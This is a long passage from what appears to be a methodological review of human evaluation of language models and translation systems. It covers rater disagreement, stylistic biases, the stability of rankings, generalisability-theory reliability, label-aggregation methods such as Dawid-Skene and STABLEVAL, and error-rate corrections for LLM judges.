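| Correct | about 100 words | 1091 | 1162 |
| Correct | about 50 words | 970 | 1029 |
| Correct, with grammar mistakes | about 100 words | 1015 | 1108 |
| One minor factual error | about 100 words | 1074 | 1137 |
| Several major factual errors | about 100 words | 1025 | 892 |

The crowd workers preferred long answers with several major factual errors to short correct ones, and even rated them slightly above correct answers with bad grammar. One of the false answers, to a question about stress, recommended ten cups of coffee a day, so some workers must have read carelessly or cared little about accuracy. The expert raters put the answers with major errors well below both the short correct answers and the ungrammatical ones.

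The experts rated a long answer with one minor error above a short correct one, by 108 points. They may have missed the error, or noticed it and reasonably preferred the more detailed answer. The gap could also be partly due to chance, because the experts judged only 200 of the 5,280 comparisons. Their ratings suggest that expertise reduces errors of this kind, but are weaker evidence that it removes them.

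Professionals also respond to presentation. In *MedArena* (2026), clinicians compared medical answers from different language models. The preferred answers had a median length of 4,386 characters, compared with 3,804 for the others. Bold text and lists were associated with winning, but length no longer was once the researchers controlled for the model and other features of style. Adjusting for style moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from second to first and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking from first to third, although the ratings changed little overall, with a correlation of 0.96 between those before and after.

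The public shows similar preferences in a much larger dataset. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analysed about 137,000 votes on Compar:IA, a French government website where anyone can compare two anonymous chatbots. Answers with one standard deviation more bold text had 11 per cent higher odds of winning, after they accounted for the model and the other text features they measured. If two answers were otherwise equal, the one with more bold text would win 52.6 per cent of the time. If one system always used that much more bold text than another of equal quality, about 2,900 votes would usually be enough to make its advantage statistically significant.

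Adjusting for formatting, length and language moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten ranks. gpt-oss-120b, which used a lot of formatting, fell 48 places.

These preferences for style are not necessarily errors. Bold text can make an answer easier to use, and a longer answer may be more complete. Hosking and colleagues' workers had to decide whether an answer was factually wrong, so letting its tone influence them was a mistake, whereas Compar:IA's users only had to say which answer they preferred. When Zilinskas and colleagues compared the rankings with outside benchmarks, they found no evidence that the adjusted ranking measured the models' abilities better than the original. They recommend publishing both rankings.

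## What happens to system rankings when the raters change

If raters like different things, hiring other raters could change which system wins. The ranking changed a lot when professional translators re-rated the systems from WMT's 2020 contest, but the translators also used a different method from the original raters. Two studies from 2026 compared raters who used the same method. In one, experts and crowd workers ranked the systems identically. In the other, the winner depended on which of three people took part.

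### Experts and crowd workers on the same answers

Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, analysed MultiPref, a set of 10,461 comparisons between answers from six language models. Two crowd workers and two screened experts judged each comparison. The two experts disagreed 50.1 per cent of the time, which left no majority between them. Jha's main analysis therefore covers only the 2,885 comparisons on which the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowd workers did too. On 9.2 per cent of these, the experts and the crowd workers picked opposite winners, yet the ranking of the six models was the same with either group's labels.

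Jha found much the same in MT-Bench. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) built it from 80 two-part questions and the answers of six models, as described in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They recruited 58 raters, mostly graduate students, whom they describe as experts, and some of the researchers voted too. On 246 comparisons where neither group was split, the researchers and the recruited raters picked opposite winners 8.5 per cent of the time, but the two groups' rankings were again identical.

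A reversal rate of 9 per cent may look like proof that experts and crowd workers have different standards, but ordinary rater error could produce it. Suppose that all four raters are equally good. Each picks the better answer with a probability of 2/3, calls a tie with a probability of 1/6 and picks the worse answer with a probability of 1/6. Two such raters agree on

(2/3)² + (1/6)² + (1/6)² = 50 per cent

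of comparisons. The other figures also come out close to the real ones:

| | Four equally good raters | MultiPref |
|---|---|---|
| Two experts disagree | 50% | 50.1% |
| Both pairs agree internally | 25% | 27.6% |
| Pairs that agree internally give different labels | 20% | 23.6% |
| Pairs that agree internally pick opposite winners | 9.9% | 9.2% |

Every comparison is equally hard for the invented raters, which is unrealistic, so the close match is partly luck. But MultiPref can't rule out this explanation, because with only two experts per comparison it can't show how often two separate pairs of experts would pick opposite winners.

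In MT-Bench, researchers apparently differed from recruited raters no more than recruited raters differed from each other. For the first part of a question, two recruited raters agreed on 63 per cent of votes, and a researcher and a recruited rater agreed on 65 per cent. For the second part, the figures were 67 and 68 per cent.

Random errors largely cancel out in a win rate, so the stable rankings aren't surprising. In MultiPref, though, a model's win rate among crowd workers was between 2.1 points lower and 2.8 points higher than among experts, and these differences had a standard deviation of 1.9 points. Each model appears in about 3,500 comparisons, so independent errors alone should move its win rate by only about one point. Some of the variation probably reflects real differences in taste, either between experts and crowd workers in general or between the particular people in each group.

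To rank the models on all 10,461 comparisons, Jha also needed a rule for cases where a pair of raters disagreed. The share of comparisons with opposite winners ranged from 2.5 to 29.8 per cent depending on the rule. Only one rule changed the ranking, moving four of the six models. Jha attributes that change to the rule itself, because MultiPref's labels favour the second answer by 1.78 to 1 and the mirror-image rule moved no model.

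### How likely a longer ranking is to change

The rater pools ranked the models identically, but this was partly luck, and Jha doesn't conclude that rankings are safe. The gaps between neighbouring models were 11.1, 2.9, 2.8, 0.8 and 2.5 points. If switching pools moves each model's win rate by about 1.9 points, it moves the gap between two models by about 2.6, so a gap of 0.8 points has a 38 per cent chance of reversing.

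Jha extends this to a ranking of ten models in three steps.

1. Spread the ten models evenly over the same range of win rates, about 20 points. Neighbours are then 2.2 points apart.
2. Assume that the change in each gap follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2.6 points. Each pair of neighbours then has about a 20 per cent chance of swapping.
3. Treat the nine pairs of neighbours as independent. The chance that at least one pair swaps is 1 − 0.8⁹, or about 0.87. With less rounding, it is 0.86.

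The same calculation gives a 0.28 chance that at least one pair swaps among six models, and a 0.9997 chance among twenty. The chance that the winner changes is much lower, at roughly one in five for ten models.

The size of the typical shift is estimated from only six models. To check the formula, Jha repeatedly resampled the MultiPref comparisons and found that the two rankings differed in 28 per cent of the samples, as the formula predicts for six models. But that prediction assumes the models are evenly spaced, and with their actual gaps the formula gives about 60 per cent. The resampling also kept the same raters' labels, so it measured the effect of changing the comparisons, not the raters. The match therefore looks like a coincidence, and 0.86 is best read as a rough guide.

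A much larger ranking does seem to change with its raters. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, had 23,404 people in the United States and Britain compare 28 models in conversation. On average, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places, compared with 1.3 for ethnic groups and 1.5 for political groups. The model magistral-medium-2506 came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and tenth among Britons aged 55 and over. Some of this variation must be chance, since many of the lower-ranked models were statistically tied. Participants also chose their own topics, so older and younger people may have tested the models on different subjects.

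### Three raters and eight systems

For *Two Emojis of Difference*, Sadab and Sakhawat asked eight language models to express the emotion of a sentence in one to five emojis. Three fluent Bangla speakers then scored each model's emojis for 290 sentences on a scale of 1 to 5, which gave 6,960 ratings. The best model averaged 3.67 and the worst 3.33.

Whether a difference between two systems' average scores is significant depends on what researchers compare it with. If one rater scores system A 0.6 points higher than system B on average, another scores it 0.4 points lower, and a third scores it 0.1 points higher, A's average lead across the three raters is 0.1 points.

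Researchers usually test whether the same three raters would still put system A ahead on new sentences, by measuring how much A's lead varies from sentence to sentence. With 290 sentences, the standard error might be 0.04, and a lead of 0.1 would be significant. To find out whether three other raters would put A ahead, researchers have to measure how much the lead varies from rater to rater. If the three raters give A leads of 0.6, −0.4 and 0.1, the average lead is still 0.1, but its standard error is 0.29, so it is not significant.

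Sadab and Sakhawat ran both tests on their data. The ratio of the differences between systems to the leftover variation in single ratings was 18.6, far above the 1 or so expected by chance. The ratio of those differences to the raters' disagreements about systems was 0.59. Of the 28 pairs of systems, 19 differed significantly by the usual test and 13 still did after a correction for running many tests, but none did when the raters counted as a sample of possible raters.

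The raters agreed on which system was better in only five of the 28 pairs. Removing one rater would have put Claude-3-Haiku first, and removing another would have put it last.

Much of the disagreement seems to have been about the number of emojis. One rater gave about 0.33 points more for each extra emoji and another gave 0.09 more, while the third showed no clear preference. The models averaged between 2.6 and 5 emojis per sentence. For the first rater, that difference was worth about 0.8 points, more than twice the final gap between the best and worst models.

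### Why more sentences can't replace more raters

Generalisability theory, a branch of psychometrics, separates these sources of variation and predicts how reliable a larger study would be. If *r* raters all score every system on the same *n* sentences, then

reliability = S / (S + P/r + I/n + E/(n × r))

*S* is the variance of the systems' true averages. *P* is the variance from raters' individual preferences among the systems, *I* is the variance from systems doing better on some sentences than on others, and *E* is the remaining variance. A reliability of 1 would mean that another group of raters scoring other sentences would reproduce the systems' averages, apart from differences in how harshly the raters score.

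Extra sentences shrink *I* and *E*, but only extra raters shrink *P*. The figures in *Two Emojis of Difference* imply that S is about 0.012, P 0.068, I 0.10 and E 0.64, which gives these results:

| Raters | Sentences | Ratings per system | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 290 | 870 | 0.34 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 3,000 | 0.34 |
| 3 | unlimited | unlimited | 0.35 |
| 10 | 290 | 2,900 | 0.62 |
| 27 | 290 | 7,830 | 0.80 |
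| 27 | 32 | 864 | 0.65 |

Reaching the common reliability target of 0.8 takes 27 raters. Even if the total number of ratings stayed the same, dividing them among 27 people would nearly double reliability.

The figure of 27 is too optimistic, however. The value of 0.012 for *S* matches the plain variance of the eight published averages, which include the three raters' likes and dislikes. If all eight systems were equally good, the averages would still have an expected variance of about 0.023 from P/3 alone, which is more than they had. The standard method subtracts this noise before estimating *S*, and here the result would be below zero. So these data provide no evidence of real differences between the systems, and they can't show how many raters would be enough.

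These results don't show that the systems are equal either. With three raters, the difference between a typical pair of systems would have to be about 0.9 points to be significant, and the best and worst systems were only 0.34 points apart. A real difference of 0.3 points would probably have gone undetected.

### Why the two studies disagree

Jha compared two groups of people, while Sadab and Sakhawat compared three individuals. One rater with unusual preferences has little effect on a large group's average but is a third of a panel of three. The systems also differed more in MultiPref, where win rates spanned 20 points and changing the raters moved them by about two points. In the emoji study, the disagreement among raters about the systems was larger than the difference between the systems.

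The emoji task probably exaggerates the problem. The raters were ordinary speakers who judged how well a few emojis captured an emotion, and their scores agreed hardly better than chance (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.014). The scale didn't specify whether five emojis are better than two. Translators who mark faults under detailed guidelines still have some room for personal taste, but less.

A medical study with a similar design suggests how much the rating method matters. In *Clinical assessment of transthoracic echocardiography skills*, Nielsen, Jensen and O'Neill (2015) had nine physicians perform heart ultrasounds on the same three patients, and two cardiologists rated all 27 scans. When the cardiologists gave an overall impression from 1 to 5, differences in which physicians each cardiologist favoured accounted for 10.1 per cent of the variance in scores. When they used a checklist covering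 each of the 26 required images, the share was 2.0 per cent.

Even for the overall impression, *P* was only about 0.15 times the variance between physicians, whereas in the emoji study it was more than five times the variance between systems. Two raters and nine physicians are a small sample, and the physicians ranged from interns to consultants, so they were easier to tell apart than eight similar language models. Still, the number of raters a study needs clearly varies greatly from task to task.

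### A sample of raters or a fixed panel

Whether raters' personal preferences count as error depends on what the result is meant to describe. According to *Modern applications of cross-classified random effects models in social and behavioral research*, researchers should treat raters as random if they want to generalise beyond those raters, and as fixed if they don't need to.

A hospital might have three senior translators approve every patient leaflet. If it wants to know which translation system will produce leaflets that those three accept, their preferences are the standard, and other translators' opinions don't matter. *P* then counts as part of what the study measures instead of as error. If the three emoji raters were a fixed panel of this kind, their study's reliability would be about 0.9 instead of 0.34 from the same data.

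When researchers call one system better than another in a published comparison, they usually mean that it is better for readers or professionals in general, not just for the three people they hired. Those three are therefore a sample, even if nobody drew them at random.

Expertise alone doesn't make a panel fixed. Nielsen and colleagues say that treating raters as fixed is reasonable if researchers deliberately chose them for a characteristic that sets them apart from other possible raters. Yet they treated their own two raters, both senior cardiologists, as a random sample from a larger pool at the hospital. Similarly, a researcher using the professional translators who rated WMT's systems can decide that only professionals' opinions count and still want a result that would hold for six other professionals.

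If a panel follows written rules and settles disputes by discussion, its results should depend less on who sits on it. That is a reason to expect a small *P*, but checking this requires a second panel.

The choice can also matter with hundreds of raters. Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, reanalysed 262 people's ratings of how offensive Reddit comments are. An earlier analysis had linked the scores to the raters' backgrounds. When Maurer and colleagues allowed for each person's general tendency to score high or low, no background characteristic had a clear effect on its own, although older raters reacted more strongly to hateful words. Their method also shrinks small effects towards zero, which may explain part of the difference between the two analyses.

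### Rankings and single labels

A ranking can stay the same despite many wrong labels because it uses only averages. Jha warns that other common uses depend on the individual labels, including checking automatic judges (language models that rate text in place of people) and training reward models (which learn from human preferences to predict which answers people will like).

Researchers usually check a judge by counting how often its labels match human labels. Jha tested three judges on samples of MultiPref. The table covers only comparisons where a judge gave the same verdict regardless of answer order.

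| Judge | Matched the experts | Matched the crowd workers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 46.9% | 53.8% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 42.7% | 47.9% |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 43.2% | 46.9% |

All three judges agreed more with the crowd workers than with the experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. A developer could make a judge look more accurate by checking it against crowd workers instead of experts. The judges' agreement figures also look less poor when compared with the experts' own, since two experts agreed with each other only about half the time.

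The evidence that the judges lean towards the crowd is modest. In Jha's planned main analysis, which included all the sampled comparisons, the differences were only 2.2 to 4.3 points, and two of the three could have been due to chance. The judges were also unreliable for reasons unrelated to the choice of raters. The larger Qwen model reversed its preference on 44.6 per cent of comparisons when Jha swapped the order of the answers. Jha suggests that the judges may have learned crowd workers' tastes during training, but could not test this without information about the training data.

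In specialist fields, LLM judges have fallen short of experts in some cases but not in others. *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (2024) compared GPT-4 with ten dietitians and ten psychologists. GPT-4 agreed with the dietitians' preferences 64 per cent of the time, while the dietitians agreed with each other 75 per cent of the time. For the psychologists, the figures were 60 and 72 per cent. The experts objected to harmful advice that GPT-4 overlooked.

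Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, found the opposite in 200 conversations about personal problems. The median weighted kappa was 0.60 between Gemini 2.5 Pro, a newer model, and the experts, and 0.58 between the experts themselves. Crowd workers agreed with the experts less. The comparison slightly favors Gemini, because the study compared its ratings with the median of three experts' ratings, which is less noisy than one expert's, but the results still show that LLM judges don't always agree with the crowd.

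Jha did not test reward models. They may work well even if some labels are wrong, since random mistakes did little harm to the network in Reidsma and Carletta's simulation. In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), researchers trained reward models after randomly swapping the preferred and rejected answers in some of the data. With 10 per cent of the labels swapped, the models' accuracy at predicting preferences fell by only 0.9 percentage points. The damage was easier to see in the average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers, which halved when about 16 per cent of the labels were wrong for one model and about 33 per cent for another.

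However, random swaps are the least harmful kind of error. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) argues that mistakes in real preference data cluster on complex or ambiguous requests, and that reward models memorise the wrong patterns. If raters regularly miss false statements in confident answers, a reward model could learn to reward confidence.

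## Reducing and correcting rating error

Researchers can try to prevent rating errors by changing how they collect ratings, or they can estimate the errors afterwards and correct for them. Correction also depends on data collection, because it needs information about the raters that many studies never record.

### Dividing the work among raters

*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2024) looks for ways to organise an evaluation so that repeating it would give the same ranking of systems. The researchers collected nearly 140,000 MQM ratings of 15 English–German and 13 English–Chinese systems from WMT 2022. Three professional translators rated every system's version of each of 181 documents. They came from a pool of seven raters for English–German and six for English–Chinese. The researchers then simulated many smaller studies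 by drawing subsets of these ratings.

The stable ranking probability measure compares two simulated studies at a time. A comparison passes if the second study keeps the order of every pair of systems that differed significantly in the first, whether or not the difference is significant again. The stable ranking probability is the share of comparisons that pass.

Having the same rater score every system's translation of a document helped most. For English–German, it roughly doubled the probability of a stable ranking compared with assigning translations at random. Giving each rater the same number of translations from every system, but of different documents, helped less. Equal numbers stop a lenient rater from raising one system's average, but a rater who is strict about legal texts can still lower the score of whichever system's legal translation they receive.

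Dividing the work equally among raters gave more stable rankings for English–German, but very unequal shares did so for English–Chinese. Pairs of English–Chinese raters agreed more than English–German pairs when ranking the systems over all the documents they shared (an average Kendall's tau of 0.85 against 0.69), but less on single documents (0.29 against 0.40). An English–Chinese rater with a large share therefore reached much the same ranking as any colleague would have, while rankings from small shares depended more on chance. Riley and colleagues still recommend equal shares, along with training and clear guidelines to reduce the noise on single documents.

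Giving raters equal shares of the work also stops one person's taste from dominating. If one of ten raters does 55 per cent of the work and the others do 5 per cent each, the ten raters' preferences cancel out only about as well as those of three raters with equal shares.

Researchers can also adjust scores after collecting them. To calculate z-scores, they subtract a rater's average from each of that rater's scores and divide by the rater's standard deviation, so strict and lenient raters carry equal weight. Using z-scores made rankings somewhat more stable, mainly in studies that ignored the advice on grouping or workload. Riley and colleagues recommend it only weakly. They also tried giving more weight to raters who mark more faults, reasoning that experts rarely invent faults but often miss them. The benefit was small and inconsistent.

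All the simulated studies used the same few raters, so they can't show how often a new team would reach the same ranking. Riley and colleagues acknowledge that a stable ranking may still be wrong.

### One rating per output, but more raters

Riley and colleagues found that, for a fixed number of ratings, rating each translation once gave more stable rankings than rating half as many twice. This is compatible with the emoji study, in which no number of extra sentences could make up for having only three raters, because the number of raters and the number of ratings per output are separate choices. For example, twenty-seven people can divide up a test set so that each output gets a single rating.

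The values in the table come from applying the reliability formula to the emoji study's variances, assuming that each rater scores all the systems on the sentences they receive. Those variances probably exaggerate the real differences between the systems, so only the comparison between rows matters.

| Raters | Sentences | Ratings per output | Ratings per system | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
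| 3 | 290 | 3 | 870 | 0.34 |
| 3 | 870 | 1 | 870 | 0.34 |
| 27 | 32 | 27 | 864 | 0.65 |
| 27 | 864 | 1 | 864 | 0.78 |

Giving the 27 raters different sentences raises reliability from 0.65 to 0.78, because the study then covers 864 sentences instead of 32.

A study with one rating per output can't measure disagreement between raters. A sensible compromise is to have several raters independently score a random part of the test set, perhaps 10 or 20 per cent, and one rater score each of the remaining outputs.

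### Rating translations side by side

Even a rater who scores every version of a text may judge them inconsistently. Under MQM, raters see one translation at a time and can mark a mistake in one version but miss it in the next. Song, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, measured how often this happens and whether seeing two translations together helps.

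The study used news translations from WMT's 2023 data and compared five pairs of similarly good systems for each language pair. The same three professional translators rated each translation with MQM one at a time, with MQM side by side, and by judging on a five-point scale which of two translations was better, without marking errors.

| | Chinese–English | English–German |
|---|---|---|
| Shared mistakes marked consistently, one at a time | 27% | 45% |
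| Shared mistakes marked consistently, side by side | 68% | 79% |
| Alpha, MQM one at a time | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Alpha, MQM side by side | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| Alpha, choice only | 0.24 | 0.24 |

Alpha measures agreement on which of two translations was better or whether they tied. It rose noticeably only for side-by-side MQM in English–German, and even there it stayed far below the usual thresholds.

The figures on consistency are stronger evidence of rater error. If a rater marks a mistake in one translation but not the same mistake in another, one of the two decisions is almost certainly wrong, and taste can't explain the difference. These errors also distort comparisons between systems, because systems that made the same mistake are rated differently.

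Consistency also improved for systems that raters had not seen side by side, from 27 to 47 per cent for Chinese–English and from 46 to 64 per cent for English–German. Song and colleagues suggest that making comparisons sharpened the raters' standards. The raters may also have been more consistent because they already knew the translations, having scored them one at a time in 2023 before returning to them in 2024.

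The rating method hardly affected which system won. All three methods ranked nine of the ten pairs of systems the same way, and the one reversal, under the choice-only method, was not statistically significant. Choosing between translations without marking faults costs about a third less than MQM and may be good enough for a simple comparison. It also produced more ties, on 19 per cent of Chinese–English segments compared with 7 per cent for ordinary MQM. Some of those ties may hide small real differences, but some of the differences found by MQM probably come from mistakes that raters marked in only one translation.

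*Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) tested how many translations to show raters at once. Professional translators marked faults in ten English–Japanese translations, nine by machines and one by a person, of 97 segments and scored them from 0 to 100. The table gives the average difference between two raters' scores for the same translation, and between one rater's scores when rating it twice.

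| Translations on screen | Seconds per segment | Gap between raters | Gap within one rater | Faults marked per segment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.8 | 20.0 | 9.7 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 55.4 | 19.0 | 14.1 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 53.7 | 17.0 | 10.5 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 59.3 | 19.0 | 8.4 | 1.6 |

Zouhar and colleagues recommend showing raters three translations at once, which took 31 per cent less time than showing one and gave the smallest gap between raters. However, raters were no more consistent with themselves, and they marked fewer errors. One argument for comparison is that seeing an error in one translation helps raters notice errors in the others, so they should have marked more. They may have left out doubtful marks or read each translation less closely. Nobody checked whether the marks were correct, so the smaller gap shows better agreement but not necessarily better accuracy.

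The number of translations on screen also affected the ranking. The human translation came fifth when raters saw one translation at a time and third when they saw three or four. A much better translation on the screen slightly affected the scores of weaker ones, although shuffling the systems spreads this effect among them.

A tutorial, clearer guidelines and a scale in steps of five produced some of the improvement without any comparison between translations. In a smaller trial that showed raters one translation at a time, these changes reduced the gap between raters from 15.9 points with ordinary ESA to 13.4.

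WMT chose contrastive ESA for its 2026 contest. Kocmi (2026) announced in *WMT26 General MT shared task* that people would rate every system, without preselection by automatic metrics. WMT also uses these raters' error annotations as the ground truth for testing programs that detect translation errors.

Such programs could also help the raters, as they did in *MQM Re-Annotation*. Popov and colleagues tested two programs, which covered 33 to 44 per cent of the faults that professional translators marked, while WMT's raters covered 21 per cent.

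### Estimating labels and rater accuracy together

When several people have labelled the same output, researchers often take a majority vote, which gives a careless rater as much weight as a careful one. Dawid and Skene's method instead alternates between estimating the labels and estimating each rater's accuracy:

1. Guess the true label of each item, usually by majority vote.
2. Treat these guesses as correct, and calculate how common each label is and each rater's confusion matrix.
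3. Use these figures to recalculate the probability of each label for every item, which gives more weight to accurate raters.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the new probabilities until they stop changing.

Suppose three translators check 12 segments for major faults.

| Number of segments | Rater A | Rater B | Rater C | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | fault | fault | no fault | fault |
| 3 | fault | no fault | fault | fault |
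| 1 | fault | no fault | no fault | no fault |
| 5 | no fault | no fault | no fault | no fault |

By majority vote, six of the twelve segments have a major fault. If the majority is right, A found all six faults and raised one false alarm, while B and C each found three and raised none.

The segment that only A marked has two possible explanations. If it has a major fault, B and C both missed it. Multiplying the share of faulty segments by the chance of each rater's answer gives

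6/12 × 6/6 × 3/6 × 3/6 = 0.125

If it has no major fault, A raised a false alarm and the other two were right:

6/12 × 1/6 × 6/6 × 6/6 = 0.083

The probability of a fault is 0.125 / (0.125 + 0.083), or 0.6, so A's answer now outweighs the other two. The other 11 labels stay the same. In the next pass, this segment counts as 0.6 of a faulty segment and 0.4 of a sound one, and the probability of a fault rises to 0.83. Further passes bring it close to 1.

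Overruling the majority is reasonable here because B and C each miss about half of the faults. If their misses are independent, both should miss the same fault about a quarter of the time. But 12 segments are too little evidence for near-certainty, and repeating the calculation adds no more. Researchers can add a small count to each cell of the confusion matrices so that no rater looks perfect after a few items.

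### Keeping the probabilities

Dawid and Skene's method is often used to pick the most probable label for each item, which discards the remaining uncertainty. *STABLEVAL* (Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues, 2026) estimates rater accuracy in much the same way but keeps the probabilities. An incorrect output is worth 0, a partly correct one 0.5 and a correct one 1. If the probabilities of these labels are 10, 30 and 60 per cent, the output scores 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.75, whereas picking the most probable label would give it 1. A system's score is the average over its outputs.

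A ranking of models should not depend on which raters took part. Bonagiri and colleagues tested this on MT-Bench by repeatedly ranking its six models with random subsets of the 65 raters. The standard deviation of a model's rank averaged 0.26 places under majority vote, 0.22 under Dawid and Skene's method and 0.20 under STABLEVAL. The three methods gave the same ranking when all the raters were included.

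The test is flawed because MT-Bench raters compared two answers, but the researchers converted each win, tie or loss into a grade for the answer itself. The same answer can beat a weak opponent and lose to a strong one, so some of what is modeled as disagreement between raters may come from the choice of opponent.

STABLEVAL made no difference on two other datasets. Each had only two systems, and every method ranked them in the same order. On a small set of medical summaries with two raters, STABLEVAL was less stable than majority vote, with a standard deviation in rank of 0.59 places compared with 0.50 for majority vote.

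In simulations, the researchers knew each system's true score, so they could measure accuracy directly. The table converts their results into the typical error of a system's score, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Simulation | Majority vote | Dawid and Skene | STABLEVAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 labels per output | 6.9 | 6.0 | 7.6 |
| 5 labels per output | 5.1 | 3.9 | 4.9 |
| 9 labels per output | 3.3 | 2.6 | 3.1 |
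| 40 per cent of raters hostile | 9.2 | 5.9 | 7.4 |

Dawid and Skene's method was the most accurate throughout. With three labels per output, which is already more than many studies collect, STABLEVAL did worse than majority vote. The choice of method barely affected the rankings. Even when 40 per cent of raters were hostile, ranking accuracy was 98.8 per cent for majority vote and 99.8 per cent for STABLEVAL. Collecting nine labels per output instead of three improved the scores much more than changing the method.

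### Correcting with known error rates

If researchers know how often people err when checking answers, they can correct a system's measured accuracy without finding out which labels are wrong. In an appendix, Choi and colleagues do this with the same correction that von Däniken and colleagues use for metrics:

true accuracy = (r − α) / (s − α)

Here r is the share of all answers that people accept, s is the share of correct answers they accept, and α is the share of wrong answers they accept.

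To compare two systems fairly, researchers need to estimate the rater error rates for each system. In an invented example, raters accept 95 per cent of both systems' correct answers, but they accept 30 per cent of A's wrong answers and only 10 per cent of B's, because A sounds more confident.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Truly correct | 70% | 75% |
| Accepted by people | 75.5% | 73.8% |
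| Corrected with the average rates | 74.0% | 71.7% |
| Corrected with each system's own rates | 70% | 75% |

Correcting both systems' scores with the same error rates widens the gap between them but doesn't change their order, as long as raters accept correct answers more often than wrong ones. Correcting with average rates can therefore make a wrong ranking look more convincing.

To estimate the rates, researchers need a set of answers whose correctness they have established more carefully, for example through adjudication. If the set had 100 correct and 100 wrong answers from each system, the corrected gap between A and B would have a standard error of about 3.8 points, no matter how many other answers people checked. That is too large to establish B's five-point lead.

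Human errors also distort tests of automatic judges. Suppose a judge is always right and 70 per cent of the answers it rates are correct. Suppose also that human raters accept 95 per cent of the correct answers and 20 per cent of the wrong ones. The judge will then reject about 8 per cent of the answers that the raters accept, and accept about 13 per cent of those they reject. A test that treats the human labels as the truth would count all these disagreements as the judge's mistakes.

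Choi and colleagues show how to correct this too. Let x be the share of all answers that are correct and that the judge accepts, and y the share that are wrong and that the judge accepts. In the example, people and the judge both accept 66.5 per cent of answers, and the judge alone accepts another 3.5 per cent:

0.95x + 0.20y = 0.665

0.05x + 0.80y = 0.035

The solution is x = 0.7 and y = 0, so the judge accepts every correct answer and no wrong ones. This calculation works only if people and the judge make mistakes independently. If a confident tone misleads both, the calculation will make the judge look better than it is.

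Calibrating a model judge may not save much human work. Choi and colleagues had eight language models judge one another's answers to multiple-choice questions with known answers. Calibrating the judge would have taken fewer human labels than directly checking a sample of answers in only 6 of 56 pairings of judge and judged model on the text benchmark MMLU-Pro, and in none on the image benchmark MMMU-Pro. These figures assume error-free human labels and unlimited free judgements by the model.

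### Mixing a few human ratings with many automatic ones

Methods that combine human and automatic ratings usually take the human ones as true. Gao and colleagues use prediction-powered inference, which in its simplest form estimates system A's lead over system B as

metric's lead on unrated items + (human lead − metric's lead on rated items)

Suppose a metric gives A a lead of 1.0 points on thousands of unrated sentences. On 200 sentences that people have also rated, the metric gives A a lead of 1.2 points, but people give B a lead of 0.5. The corrected estimate of A's lead is 1.0 + (−0.5 − 1.2) = −0.7, which puts B ahead.

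The formula treats all disagreement on the rated sentences as the metric's bias. If the raters' oversights favoured B by an average of one point, A is actually ahead by 0.3, and more metric scores would not reveal this. Deriu and colleagues' correction for preference ratings relies on the same assumption.

Researchers could correct the human ratings first and then use them to correct the metric. They would need the raters' error rates for each system, and the final result would have to include the uncertainty in those rates.

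### Where correction fails

Errors that raters share distort the results of Dawid and Skene's method and STABLEVAL too. If the guidelines allow British spellings but two of three raters mark them as faults, both methods will probably underestimate the third rater's accuracy.

Researchers can find oversights that raters share by planting faults in the text, because they know where those faults are without consulting the raters. This method finds only the kinds of oversight that researchers thought to test for.

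Correction also fails when too few people rate the same segments. If each rater has separate rates for missing and inventing faults, two raters have four error rates between them, and the share of segments that are truly faulty is a fifth unknown. The two raters' answers supply only three independent numbers, so many combinations of error rates fit equally well. Three raters are just enough, because they supply seven numbers for seven unknowns.

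Each rater also needs to label enough items of each kind. If a rater labels 40 segments and only four have major faults, the estimate of their miss rate is based on four cases.

Questions with no single right answer cause a different problem. Suppose 60 per cent of people prefer short answers and 40 per cent prefer thorough ones, whatever the topic. A system that writes short answers should win 60 per cent of the votes against one that writes thorough ones. But if many people rate each item, a method that estimates one true label per item will mark the short answer as better almost every time. This raises the system's estimated win rate to nearly 100 per cent and makes everyone who prefers thorough answers look like a poor rater.

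Keeping STABLEVAL's probabilities doesn't solve this, because they measure uncertainty about which label is true, not how many people hold each view, and that uncertainty disappears as ratings accumulate. Bonagiri and colleagues themselves warn that such models can hide minority views. For questions of taste, researchers should publish the 60–40 split instead.

### What studies should report

Zouhar and Kocmi note that researchers who do use human evaluation often improvise a protocol and document it poorly. To judge how much rater error could have affected a result, readers need to know:

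- who the raters were, how many outputs from each system each person rated, and whether one person rated every system's version of an item
- the full guidelines, how many outputs raters saw at once, and the typical time they spent on each
- which raters or ratings the researchers excluded, and the results with and without them
- how closely raters agreed before any discussion, with a confidence interval, for the scores that decide the result
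- how often raters changed their own ratings on a second look
- what share of known or planted faults raters missed, separately for each system
- how the researchers combined the ratings, and whether leaving out any one rater changes the ranking.

Publishing every individual rating with an anonymous code for the rater lets others check most of this themselves.

The miss rate for each system is probably the least common item on the list and the most useful, because raters can agree closely and still favour one system. Measuring it takes many planted faults. Researchers need about 80 per system for an 80 per cent chance of detecting that raters find 60 per cent of one system's faults and 80 per cent of another's. If the rates are 62 and 69 per cent, they need about 720 per system for the same chance, and a difference that small could reverse the order of two close systems.

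Researchers who can't do this can still use the ratio of the two systems' fault points to state how unevenly raters would have to treat the systems to change the result. A reader who knows that the winning system writes much more smoothly can then judge how likely such uneven treatment is.
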